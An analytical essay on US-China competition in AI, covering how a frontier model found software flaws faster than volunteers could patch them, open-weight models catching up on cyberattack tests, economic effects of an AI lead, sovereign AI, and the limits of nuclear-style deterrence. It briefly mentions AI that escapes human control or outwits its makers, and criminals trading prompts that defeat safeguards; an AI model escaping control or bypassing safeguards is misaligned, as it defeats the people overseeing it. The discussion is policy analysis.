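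When Mozilla ran Mythos Preview on the code of Firefox 150, it uncovered 271 security flaws and repaired them. With Opus 4.6 it had found less than a tenth as many in Firefox 148. According to Anthropic, Mozilla fixed more Firefox security bugs in April than in all of 2025. TechRepublic's *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026) quotes Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley: "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively." But Mozilla owns its code, employs engineers to fix it and can send the new version straight to its users.

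Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. By 22 May it had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic says maintainers take two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, but that average can include only finished patches, so it leaves out the slowest cases.

The queue then grew. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Patrick Garrity (2026) of the security firm VulnCheck counts 26,153 findings in Anthropic's public records almost five months into the project. About a tenth had reached a maintainer, and 202 were listed as fixed. Anthropic's own dashboard listed 421 fixes, and Garrity could not reconcile the two figures, but even the higher one is under 2 per cent of the findings. At the reporting pace of those five months, Anthropic would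 need more than four years just to report what it had already found.

Many of these findings are minor, and some are mistakes. The model also seems to exaggerate how serious they are. In April, Anthropic's contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity ratings in 89 per cent of 198 reports. But when Garrity compared flaws that both the model and the software's maintainers had rated, the model had called 91.5 per cent of them high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3 per cent. The maintainers are probably the better judges, because they know whether an outsider can reach the faulty code.

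Businesses patched their own code much faster than open-source volunteers did. In three weeks, customers of a new Anthropic security tool patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities with Opus 4.7, a publicly available model. The comparison with the 75 open-source patches is rough because not all of the businesses' vulnerabilities were serious. It still suggests that having people with the authority and time to change the code mattered more than having the most advanced model.

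### How long the window lasted

Suppose that D is the number of days from the leader's model becoming available until a particular flaw has a patch that users have installed, and W is the number of days until attackers get a comparable model. The flaw is then open to those attackers for

max(0, D − W) days

Suppose, hypothetically, that W is 140 days. If the defender takes 30 days to check a report, 14 to write the patch and 60 to install it, D is 104 days in total and the defender finishes in time. If a backlog stretches the checking to 120 days, D is 194 and the flaw is exposed for 54 days. A better model shortens only the search for the flaw, which comes before all these steps.

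The real W depends on who the attacker is.

| Model | Available to others | Time after 7 April | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI, closed) | April 2026 | Weeks | Finished AISI's simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI, open-weight) | Late July 2026 | About 3.5 months | Finished the same attack in 1 of 10 |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai, open-weight) | August 2026 | 4 to 5 months | Wrote 50 working Chrome exploits in 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview |

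OpenAI was close behind Anthropic. On launch day, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was finishing a similar model for a small set of companies. GPT-5.5 came within weeks but did not catch up. In AISI's tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the simulated network attack in six of ten attempts, twice as many as GPT-5.5, and Epoch AI rated it much better at writing exploits. For ordinary criminals and foreign governments, the most useful end date for the window is the arrival of an open-weight model, because its developer cannot monitor users or withdraw it. By that measure the window lasted four to five months. It may have been shorter against China's own agencies, which could have had access to unreleased models. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios it would be "arrogant and foolish" to assume they had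 no good private models.

The exploit counts in Kumari (2026), *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, come from Anthropic's tests. The difference between 50 and 56 successes is small enough to be chance. Anthropic has a commercial interest in warning people about a rival's free model, but testers without that interest also rated GLM-5.3 highly. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, American government evaluators called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks and put it about four months behind the leading American systems. The security firm Irregular saw it complete three of 13 multi-stage attacks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test, so by the autumn GLM-5.3 had matched April's leading models on one skill,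 but the leading models had since improved.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 caught up sooner than earlier trends implied. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the usual lag at four to seven months. If Mythos Preview was also seven months ahead of trend, open models should have needed 11 to 14 months to match it. AISI had warned that its estimate did not predict how quickly open models would repeat so large a jump. GLM-5.3 probably caught up faster partly because Z.ai focused on these skills. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained the model to find vulnerabilities by having it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments.

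Chinese analysts had taken the American announcement seriously. One wrote that China was still sharpening its swords while "the other side has suddenly mounted a fully automatic Gatling gun". Anthropic chose this quotation for a paper that argues for a large American lead. Z.ai partly imitated Anthropic's response. It first gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners and held back the weights for two weeks, about the average time Anthropic gives for writing a single patch, but then published them.

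Under Anthropic's disclosure rules, a maintainer gets up to 90 days to fix a flaw, and users get another 45 to install the patch before Anthropic publishes the details. For a flaw reported on launch day, those 135 days ended on 20 August, the month in which GLM-5.3 appeared. Anthropic reported most of its findings after launch day or not at all. The time before GLM-5.3 appeared was therefore long enough for Mozilla but far too short for the open-source queue.

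Attackers can use a published patch to work out what flaw it fixes. Anthropic's researchers gave a small version of GLM-5.3 public information about a recently disclosed Chrome flaw and another known flaw. The model combined them into a working exploit in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention and at a cost of $20.40. Anyone who had installed the updates was safe from it. But each patch that the leader's model produces also gives attackers a hint, so a burst of defensive work can leave people who update slowly worse off than before.

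### Attacks outside the laboratory

Real attacks lagged behind these tests. In June, AI-written attack code was still often poor. A researcher quoted in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) said criminals' skill in using these models had not caught up with their ambitions. The same month, leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was only months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats.

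Open-weight models had already removed one obstacle for criminals, which was having to buy malicious chatbots, prompts that defeat safeguards and stolen access keys from one another. With GLM-5.2, they could run a model on their own computers and have it write fraudulent emails and scripts. The trade in stolen keys complicates the argument for having a lead in AI, because some attackers may be using the leading country's own models. American companies sell millions of customers access to their strong models, so they cannot easily keep every criminal out.

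Cheap models are also good at finding flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a November test in which the Israeli firm A Security hid flaws in web applications built for the purpose, so that no model could have trained on them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of the flaws in every run, more than any of the five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. It cost $0.81 for each confirmed flaw, against $9.54 to $31.85 for the closed models. Those prices leave out parts of the process, and the test did not include Anthropic's models. Still, an attacker looking for ordinary flaws in ordinary websites has little reason to pay for a frontier model.

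Very little is public about whether any government used the lead to attack. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Communist Party could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. By the same reasoning, the US government had a similar opportunity in April, and the National Security Agency tested Mythos. How the agency used the results is secret, so the public evidence is almost entirely about defence.

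### A rival's model and your own defences

Daniel Remler, a former State Department adviser on AI, thinks officials should judge Chinese models by what they can do, not by how far they trail American ones. In *Red Lines*, a report for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Remler (2026) reviews models from seven Chinese developers and concludes that they can already contribute meaningfully to offensive cyber operations. He argues that policy based on rankings makes officials complacent when the US lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks. He recommends that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release.

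Kimi K3's record supports him. In July it trailed the best American models badly, as a joint test of Chrome exploits by UK AISI and CAISI showed. Yet the institutes also found that it could finish the simulated network attack, and concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended businesses without human help once it had access to their networks. American models finish the attack more often, but that does not protect such businesses.

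The gap does matter against a well-defended target. K3 finished in one attempt out of ten and the best American model in seven. If failed attempts go unnoticed, K3 can make up for its low reliability by trying again. Ten independent attempts give it a 1 − 0.9¹⁰ chance of at least one success, or about 65 per cent. If the first failure alerts the defenders and they shut the intruder out, K3 has a 10 per cent chance and the American model 70 per cent. The quality of the attacker's model therefore matters more when defences are good, because poor defences let a cheap model do nearly as well as an expensive one. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* likewise finds that closed models' remaining advantage is mostly in reliability over long operations.

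This also shows a limit to Remler's approach. How dangerous a cyber capability is depends on the systems it might attack, so a red line would have to move whenever defenders improved. The 32-step attack threatens a clinic with no security staff but may not threaten a large bank. To know its risk, a government would need to test its own hospitals and water companies as carefully as it tests Chinese models, but Remler's recommendations concentrate on the models.

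A domestic lead therefore does little for a country whose systems stay unpatched, because attackers can afford to try every target. AISI estimated that one long run of its network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, so one attempt on each of 1,000 hospitals would cost about $46,000. GLM-5.2 usually stalled about a third of the way through, but its successors get further. If 950 of the hospitals had kept up with their updates, the attacker would still have 50 to choose from. Patching would help those 50 whether or not the threat of retaliation could also protect them.

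The benefits of the lead also reach other countries. Mozilla's 271 fixes went into a browser used in both China and America, and a hospital in Brazil can install the same Linux updates as one in Ohio. A country with no frontier laboratory could be safer than the country that found the flaws if it installs updates within days while hospitals in the other country take a year.

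## What does falling behind cost outside the battlefield?

Trailing in AI can harm a country even if nobody attacks it. Its economy may grow more slowly than a rival's, and its ministries and hospitals may come to depend on a company that answers to a foreign government. The economic loss probably matters most in the long run. Researchers at OpenAI, a company that has often invoked competition with China, write that general-purpose technologies and shifts in economic strength have often changed the balance of power more than particular weapons have.

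### From AGI to national power

In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes assumes that AGI exists or is imminent, and asks how the United States or China could gain or lose power from it. He proposes five mechanisms:

1. faster economic growth and higher output
2. a stronger hold on what people around the world read and hear
3. new kinds of military power
4. AI that pursues the wrong goals on a large scale or escapes human control
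5. knock-on effects on politics

Some of these could weaken the country that builds AGI first. A system that escapes control may do the most damage there, and mass unemployment could divide its society. Stokes therefore recommends programmes to cushion AGI's effects on American society.

Stokes argues that building AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because a state would still have to turn the technology into wealth and influence. To do that, AGI would need to perform valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives. If an hour of an engineer's work cost $200 in computing and engineers charged $100, AGI would be a scientific achievement, but its inventor would gain no economic advantage until the price fell. He also advises Washington to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first, which makes sense only if the second-place country could still catch up.

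Stokes calls his method informed speculation, and there is no AGI to test it on. There is evidence about earlier technologies.

### Machine tools and the rise of the United States

In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Jeffrey Ding argues that great powers rose by spreading a general-purpose technology through their whole economy, which took decades. Many other scholars think they rose by inventing new technologies first and monopolising a few fast-growing industries.

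His account of machine tools starts with puddling, a process for making cheap wrought iron that the British ironmaster Henry Cort developed in the 1780s. In Stanford HAI's *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal*, Ding points out that iron goods made up only a modest share of British exports and did not bring Britain large monopoly profits. The effect on growth came after about 1815, once cheap iron had encouraged precision machining and the use of iron machinery in many industries.

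The United States built on those advances between 1870 and 1914. Machine tools are powered machines, such as lathes and milling machines, that cut metal to shape. When they cut accurately enough, copies of a part are identical, and workers can assemble a product without filing each piece to fit. American manufacturers used similar machine tools to make guns, sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars, so an improvement in one industry soon helped the others.

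Germany had the more celebrated scientists and led the chemical industry, yet the United States pulled ahead in productivity. Ding attributes this to its broad supply of engineers who could apply known techniques. He calls the institutions that train them "skill infrastructure". In Britain they had included mechanics' institutes that held night lectures, and in the computer age they were university computer science departments.

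Ding uses Japan in the 1980s to test the opposite case. Japan led in consumer electronics and semiconductors, so the usual theory predicted that it would overtake the United States. It did not, Ding argues, because American firms used computers more widely. He applies the same reasoning to AI. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony?* (2024), a review of the book, quotes his conclusion that any transition between America and China will depend on spreading AI "throughout their economies over many decades". He thought the United States was better placed to do that, and that it worried too much about inventions leaking to China.

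*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) collects reviews of Ding's theory and his reply. Daniel Drezner objects that the theory identifies the important technology only in hindsight. Ding answers that researchers can make a reasonable early guess by counting how many technical fields adopt a technology's vocabulary in their patents. David Kang argues that Japan had too few people ever to match the American economy, whereas China has four times America's population. Ding replies that Japan came closer than China has, since Japan's GDP reached 71 per cent of America's in the 1990s and China's is now about 65 per cent.

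Kang's figures also roughly indicate the effects of falling behind. Japan's economy grew by just under 1 per cent a year from 1990 to 2019, from $4.7 trillion to $6.2 trillion in constant dollars. At 3 per cent a year it would have reached about $11 trillion. Kang blames a failure to reform, so Japan illustrates the effects of slow growth in general. It lost a great deal of relative weight but remained rich and independent. However, it had an American security guarantee throughout, and neither China nor the United States has a stronger ally to protect it.

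### If AI speeds up its own research

Two of the reviewers, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, ask whether AI is different from earlier technologies because its ability to replicate itself could drive its spread. Ding's reply does not address this question. A machine tool could not design a better machine tool, but if the best AI does the research that produces its successor, the first inventor may move further ahead each year, and a better adopter may not have decades in which to overtake it.

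Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, offers a way to analyse this. He models two competing economies, a leader and a follower. The follower imitates the leader's technology, which shrinks the technology gap at a rate a, and catches up in using it, which shrinks the deployment gap at a rate b. Two effects work in the opposite direction. Wider use teaches the leader how to improve its AI (with strength β), and better AI is easier to deploy (with strength ρ). As long as chips are not the bottleneck, a lead widens when

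β × ρ > a × b

In Sytsma's model, the lead widens when β × ρ is greater than a × b. In one of his illustrations, AI progress stalls and followers catch up easily. He sets a and b at 0.25, β at 0.05 and ρ at 0.1, so β × ρ is 0.005, a × b is 0.0625, and the lead fades. In another, a and b are 0.2 and β and ρ are both 0.9, so β × ρ is 0.81, a × b is 0.04, and the lead widens even though no AI is improving itself. Self-improving AI makes the value of a negative, because a bigger technology gap then produces a still bigger one. This makes a × b negative, so the lead always widens.

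Sytsma simulated thousands of combinations of such numbers. The two economies converged in about 20 per cent of them. The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 39 to 62 per cent, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly capital adjusted. Self-improving AI was present in 96 per cent of those cases. When the lead widened less than that, the leader ended up about 30 per cent richer on average.

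These percentages depend on the model's assumptions and are not probabilities of these outcomes in the real world. Sytsma drew the self-improvement parameter uniformly from between −0.30 and 0.50, so five-eighths of his simulations assumed that a technology lead reinforces itself. Someone who thought that unlikely would choose a different range and get far fewer extreme results. The model also assumes that AGI can fully replace human labour and stays under control.

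Two of Sytsma's findings depend less on that choice. A head start of 24 months led to convergence about as often as one of three months, so whether a feedback loop exists matters more than the size of the initial lead. Waiting to respond is also much riskier when AI can improve itself. If the follower began a strong campaign to restrict the leader's chips and supply chains once the leader was five times richer, this averted the extreme outcome in 93 per cent of cases without self-improving AI, but in only 12 per cent of cases with it.

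Bill Drexel of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, doubts that either country will pull far ahead. In *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (2026), he points out that Chinese laboratories trail by only months. That is good evidence about the past few years, when people still directed most AI research, but weaker evidence about a period in which AI directs it.

### Adoption and productivity so far

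Until such a loop appears, the economic benefit of AI depends on both the quality of the model and how many firms use it. As a first approximation,

gain in output = s × c × u

where s is the share of the economy's costs that AI can affect, c is the proportion by which it cuts them, and u is the share of firms using it. Suppose s is 20 per cent in both of two countries. The first has the better model, which cuts costs by 40 per cent, but only a quarter of its firms use it, so it gains 2 per cent. The second cuts costs by 30 per cent with a weaker model that half its firms use, and gains 3 per cent.

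The United States is a little like the first country. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 31.3 per cent of working-age Americans used AI in early 2026, compared with 70.1 per cent in the United Arab Emirates. The United States ranked 21st. By the second quarter its share had risen to 33 per cent, but it still ranked 21st, according to 凤凰网's *微软报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary of Microsoft's figures.

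Forsal.pl's *AI dodatkowo pogłębia podział świata na bogatą północ i ubogie południe?*, a Polish news article, reports that China's share was lower still, at 16.4 per cent in the first quarter. But China has about 970 million people of working age and the United States about 220 million, so these shares imply that China has more users, roughly 160 million compared with 70 million.

The Chinese number is doubtful. Microsoft works from anonymous data on its own platforms and adjusts for its market share in each country, and Chinese official statistics put adoption much higher. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that the estimates for Russia, Iran and parts of China are especially uncertain. Microsoft also counts anyone who visited one of 19 AI tools even once, so one-time and daily users count the same. None of these figures cover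 AI in factories, where China's government is concentrating much of its effort.

Evidence on productivity is thinner. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* cites a JPMorgan estimate that AI investment contributed 1.1 percentage points to American growth in the first half of 2025. That figure measures spending, so a new data centre counts towards it during construction even if nobody ever uses the centre productively.

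Studies of workers have found uneven gains from AI. In a study of about 5,000 customer-support staff, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by about 15 per cent, with the largest gains among novices. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied 25,000 Danish workers in occupations exposed to chatbots and found average time savings of about 3 per cent and almost no effect on pay or hours. Both studies cover models much weaker than today's, so they probably understate what current systems can do. Even so, they give reason to doubt that a better model quickly makes a country richer. Computers took decades to show up in productivity statistics, and the gains went to countries that had reorganised work around them.

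### More than one race

Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief under President Biden, thinks it is a mistake to see AI competition as a single race. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), he argues that the United States and China are competing in several areas at once, including frontier models, computing infrastructure, global standards, and the use of AI in robots and factories. Leading in one does not guarantee leading in another. He expects "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which American firms sell the most advanced AI services while Chinese firms spread cheaper technology abroad and build AI into machines.

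Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) at the research firm Rhodium Group reach a compatible result in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, which examines the industry layer by layer. They judge that the G7 countries and their partners dominate semiconductors, cloud computing and digital applications and have a slight edge in connectivity, while China dominates critical raw materials and connected devices and leads in energy. They rate the two sides as level in models, although measurements have put China six or seven months behind.

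Kahl's conclusion is sound for now, but it depends on the layers staying separate. AI that could design chips, run factories and direct its own improvement would link them, and a lead in models might then become a lead in the other layers. At present, each side controls something the other needs, which limits how far either can go in cutting the other off, but smaller countries have much less to bargain with.

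### Influence through exported models

An exported model can give its maker's government influence over what foreign users read and whether they can keep using the model. Drexel worries mainly about what they read. Chinese regulations require AI systems to uphold "core socialist values", and he expects cheap Chinese models to spread the Communist Party's view of history and politics abroad. He thinks China's low prices and its experience as a developing country give it an advantage in poorer countries.

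DeepSeek's growth supports the point about price. Its free chatbot and open-weight model removed financial and technical barriers to use, according to The Decoder's *UAE leads with 64% AI adoption rate*. MPost's *Microsoft Highlights Growing AI Divide* (2026) reports that DeepSeek grew significantly across Africa, helped by promotion and partnerships with companies such as the Chinese equipment maker Huawei.

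Drexel's own history of the internet weakens his fear about values. American engineers designed an open network, and China turned it into a tool for censorship. Foreigners can likewise change a Chinese open-weight model. In early 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided. Most people, though, will use the free chatbot without retraining it. They may get an evasive answer about Taiwan, but it is much harder to say whether that changes what they think.

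China gains less power to coerce from an open-weight model than the United States gains from a closed one, because a foreign ministry that has copied the weights can keep using them. By contrast, the owner of a hosted model can alter it overnight, read what users type, or switch it off.

### What smaller countries risk

Countries other than the two superpowers can do little about the frontier itself. Segal reports that American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, 33 times what Washington spent on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. Canada's and Poland's civilian research budgets will not be on that scale either. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a report from a Canadian think tank's workshop, lists among the dangers economic and military decline from adopting AI too slowly and the gradual displacement of human decision-makers from adopting it too much.

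South Korea shows how well a country can do with foreign models. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 16 on the Korean university entrance exam, GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100. Microsoft considers GPT-4o the point at which AI became useful for everyday tasks in Korean. By mid-2026 about 41 per cent of working-age Koreans used AI, a larger share than in the United States. A country in this position loses very little by being behind unless it is cut off from foreign models.

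OpenAI and Anthropic already do not offer their services in Russia, Iran, Cuba or Belarus. People there could still use DeepSeek, a free substitute, and by late 2025 these four countries were among its heaviest users, according to MPost's summary of Microsoft's data. Many Russians chose DeepSeek even though they had domestic models from the technology company Yandex and the state-controlled Sberbank. The data on Russia and Iran are poor, but they fit the idea that people prefer a good foreign model to a weaker domestic one. Those who use DeepSeek's own chatbot now depend on China instead of the United States.

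"Sovereign AI" is the usual name for government programmes meant to reduce such dependence. The term covers quite different purchases, which protect against different risks.

| Purchase | If a foreign supplier cuts access | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A domestic model trained from scratch | It keeps working, if the country has servers to run it | Expensive, and soon out of date |
| Domestic data centres running open-weight models | They keep working, with a somewhat weaker model | The chips are foreign, and replacements may stop |
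| A treaty guaranteeing access | The treaty should prevent the cut | If the promise fails, the country has nothing |

In an invented example, a foreign model provides $10 million of value a day to a country's public services, and replacing it without a fallback would take 180 days, about as long as the Pentagon gave itself to replace Claude. A cut-off would cost the country $1.8 billion. If it had already tested an open-weight model on its own servers, it might switch in a week and keep 80 per cent of the value. It would then lose about $416 million, made up of $70 million in the first week and $346 million over the remaining 173 days. With a 5 per cent chance of a cut-off each year, the fallback would save an average of about $69 million a year.

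A domestic model as good as the foreign one would save at most the remaining $416 million, which at the same odds is worth about $21 million a year. Training a leading system costs many times that, and the country would have to keep spending to match foreign models. Building one is therefore poor insurance unless a cut-off is very likely or a weaker model would be useless.

Domestic compute is therefore the best protection against this risk for most countries, provided they test the fallback before they need it. Servers can run whichever open-weight model is best at the time, and any domestic model would need them too. Installed chips also keep working after an embargo, so a country's AI capacity would decline slowly instead of stopping suddenly. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), an Austrian policy analysis, calls this condition "managed dependency".

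A treaty can preserve a country's access to the newest closed models, which its own servers cannot do. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations, a country with excellent data centres but no agreement had to wait for a comparable open-weight model. An agreement would be much stronger if the supplier installed a copy of its model on servers in the customer's country, because the service would then keep running without updates if the supplier broke its promise. Developers would resist, because each copy abroad is another that thieves could steal. Stokes advises Washington to avoid "unnecessary constraints on other countries' sovereign choices", which suggests a reason to agree, since customers who fear a cut-off may go to China.

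Domestic models still make sense for some purposes. An intelligence service may not want to trust a model trained abroad, and commercial laboratories may neglect a language that few paying customers speak. By Ding's reasoning, the most valuable product of a sovereign AI programme may be the engineers it trains, who can help hospitals and factories use anyone's model. A government could also train engineers by expanding university courses.

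The open-weight fallback depends on developers, at present mostly Chinese companies, continuing to publish strong models. If they stopped, a country would keep the models it had downloaded, but these would soon be outdated. At the pace METR measured, the longest software tasks a two-year-old model could complete would be only about a hundredth as long as those the newest model could.

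## Does mutually assured destruction apply to generative AI?

Spare servers and open-weight models protect a country against losing a foreign AI service, but they don't prevent an attack. Since the 1960s, Washington and Moscow have relied on mutually assured destruction (MAD) to deter the worst attacks. People who want their country to race often say that nothing equivalent would protect it if it fell behind in AI. They are mostly right that MAD does not apply to AI, but there are two opposite reasons for thinking so, and only one supports a race.

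Scott Bessent, the American Treasury Secretary, assumes that AI will become too powerful for older weapons to deter. Erica Lonergan, a political scientist at Columbia University, thinks AI is too ordinary for mutually assured destruction to apply. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than nuclear weapons, and not a military capability in itself.

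### The "nuclear fallacy"

*The Nuclear Fallacy*, an article published in January 2026 by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, gives the fullest version of Bessent's reason, though it concerns AGI rather than today's chatbots. It argues that the Cold War did not turn into open war because neither side could destroy the other's ability to retaliate. The first country to build AGI could destroy that ability, on this account, because its system would improve itself at machine speed, sabotage the rival's project and lock the rival out of its own networks before the rival knew it had lost. Neither side could therefore risk waiting, and both would deploy unsafe systems to avoid coming second, a situation the article calls the "suicide region".

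Its history is slightly off. It describes Soviet leaders in 1960 as knowing that American submarines and hardened silos would survive a surprise attack, but the first American ballistic missile submarine began its first patrol only in November of that year, and the silos followed in 1962. MAD developed only after both governments had spent years and a great deal of money building forces that could survive, so the lack of an equivalent for AI today does not prove that nobody could create one.

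The argument depends on the winner taking everything. The article describes a "monopolist interval" during which one side can act with impunity. According to the article, AGI would make this interval nearly infinite, but for today's models it is short. OpenAI came close to Anthropic's Mythos Preview within weeks, and an open-weight Chinese model nearly matched it at writing exploits within five months. There is no public sign that the United States used that time to lock China out of anything. A winner would also have to stop others from following, but Chinese laboratories distil American models and publish their own.

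So the premise is false for generative AI as it exists. It could become true if AI sped up its own development so much that followers never caught up, and nobody can rule that out. The article hedges the premise, calling the winner's advantage "likely total" and saying that the winner could "theoretically" prevent retaliation, but it concludes much more confidently that states will rationally ignore the risk of extinction.

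### MAD's conditions, one at a time

MAD kept the peace between two countries under particular conditions, and generative AI meets few of them.

| Condition | Nuclear weapons | Generative AI today |
|---|---|---|
| An attack does unacceptable damage | Yes, beyond any dispute | Not so far |
| Retaliation survives a first blow | Yes, with submarines or other protected forces | Yes, because retaliation need not use AI |
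| The forbidden act is discrete and visible | Yes, a launch or test | No, use and improvement are gradual |
| The victim knows who attacked | Almost always | Often uncertain |
| Few people can decide to attack | Yes, the leaders of nine states | No, companies and criminals have the tools too |
| Both sides are safe if nobody attacks | Largely | Only partly |

**Unacceptable damage.** The political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought nuclear deterrence worked because leaders could make "easy calculations of what one country can do to another" (Zatsepina, 2026, *Waltzing into uncertainty*). The damage from an AI-enabled attack is hard to calculate. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (2026), Michael Sulmeyer of RAND finds that cyber operations have rarely had broad and lasting effects because attackers could not predict the results, were hindered by secrecy rules,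 and had too few experts. He expects AI agents to make strategic attacks considerably more feasible, mainly by relieving the shortage of experts. Attackers may still find effects hard to predict, which would make their threats less effective as deterrents.

**Surviving an attack.** An enemy could bomb data centres because their locations are fixed, but a model itself is easy to hide. Stored at one byte each, the 2.8 trillion parameters of Moonshot's Kimi K3 would fit on a single hard drive, although running the model would still take many chips. A nuclear power that lost every data centre would still have its submarines, so the vulnerability of data centres matters less than it might seem. Whether AI could help an enemy find those submarines is a separate question that concerns sensors and missiles more than language models.

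Deterrence is easier when the act to be deterred is discrete and visible. Iskander Rehman, a strategist writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, compares the arrival of superintelligence with the first Soviet atomic test in 1949. In the days and weeks after the test, paper filters on American and British aircraft caught radioactive particles. Even so, some senior American officials refused to believe that the Soviet Union had the bomb until they saw more evidence. Rehman expects no equivalent of those filters for superintelligence, and thinks people may take some time to agree that it exists. Generative AI presents the same difficulty on a smaller scale. A government can tell a rival not to launch a missile, but it would struggle to say which of thousands of small improvements to software are forbidden when the rival's hospitals and army both use that software.

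**Attribution.** A threat to retaliate works only if the victim can identify the attacker. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that AI could make confident attribution impossible, both for sophisticated cyberattacks and for biological weapons whose effects take a long time to appear. In *Dark models*, Lee (2026) argues that AI is already making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish. Analysts often recognise hackers by their habits, such as reusing code and working regular hours. An AI agent can write new code for each target and work at any hour, so it leaves fewer of these clues.

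In the best-known case, Anthropic found in 2025 that Chinese hackers had used AI agents to carry out 80 to 90 per cent of an espionage campaign, with people stepping in only for a few critical decisions, according to TechRadar's *Agentic attacks demand agentic defenses*, an opinion piece by a software executive. But the agents ran on Claude, so Anthropic could watch them, shut them down and work out who was behind them. Hackers who run an open-weight model on their own servers leave its developer no record of their activity. Intelligence agencies might still identify them from informants or intercepted messages, though probably more slowly.

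**Few decision-makers.** Governments isolated the scientists who built the American and Soviet bombs, whereas private companies lead in AI and some publish their models for anyone to use. Lonergan adds that a government trying to deter AI attacks may have to influence companies as well as rival states, and will need help from domestic companies whose interests differ from its own. Rehman points out that nuclear security comes down to controlling people, through locks, treaties and chains of command, whereas AI safety also means controlling a system that might outwit its makers. No government can threaten such a system as it threatens a rival's leaders.

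Lonergan stresses that a deterrent threat has to include reassurance, so that an opponent who complies expects to escape punishment. Under MAD, a government that does not launch can expect to survive. Mutual restraint would offer less safety with generative AI. A truce on AI-enabled attacks between Washington and Beijing would be valuable, but criminals would still use the same models, accidents would still happen, and the economy of a country that adopted AI slowly would still grow more slowly than its rival's.

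The nuclear comparison can still be useful despite these differences. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It found that many of them use the comparison in ways that do not need the two technologies to be alike, such as borrowing precise terms or identifying policies that would fail. Rehman also thinks Cold War theory still helps, and he mentions the stability-instability paradox, in which two sides that are confident neither will start a nuclear war may feel freer to harm each other in smaller ways. MAD may therefore encourage AI-enabled attacks that stay well below the nuclear level.

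### Three attacks on one scale

An attacker holds back when p × C > B, where p is the chance that the victim identifies the attacker multiplied by the chance that it then retaliates. All the numbers in this table are invented and use the same arbitrary units.

| | Nuclear strike | AI-run intrusion | AI-run influence campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of success | 1,000 | 20 | 10 |
| Chance of success | 50% | 50% | 10% |
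| **Expected gain, B** | **500** | **10** | **1** |
| Chance victim identifies attacker | 100% | 40% | 30% |
| Chance it then retaliates | 90% | 30% | 10% |
| Cost of retaliation, C | 10,000 | 50 | 20 |
| **Expected cost, p × C** | **9,000** | **6** | **0.6** |
| Result | Holds back | Attacks | Attacks |

The nuclear case has an enormous margin because C is so large.

The intrusion is close to the threshold, so either better attribution or a harder target could stop it, as in the port example. But if the attacker switched to an open-weight model and cut the chance of identification to 20 per cent, p × C would fall to 3. The attack would then be worthwhile even if the network were hardened enough to cut the chance of success to 25 per cent, where B is 5.

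AI also lowers the attacker's own expenses, which the formula leaves out. Suppose the intrusion used to need a team of experts who cost 5 units. The net gain was 5, less than the expected punishment of 6, so the government held back. If AI agents do the work for almost nothing, the net gain rises to almost 10 and the government attacks. Deterrence has failed even though the threat is as strong as before and the defences are no worse. Sulmeyer thinks AI will relieve the shortage of such experts.

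The influence campaign gains its sponsor very little, but it is hard to deter with threats of punishment. Such threats are hard to believe because few governments would start a serious confrontation over fake accounts, and some run similar campaigns themselves. Removing the accounts faster is more promising. If that cut the campaign's chance of success to 5 per cent, B would fall to 0.5 and the campaign would no longer be worth running.

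### What still deters

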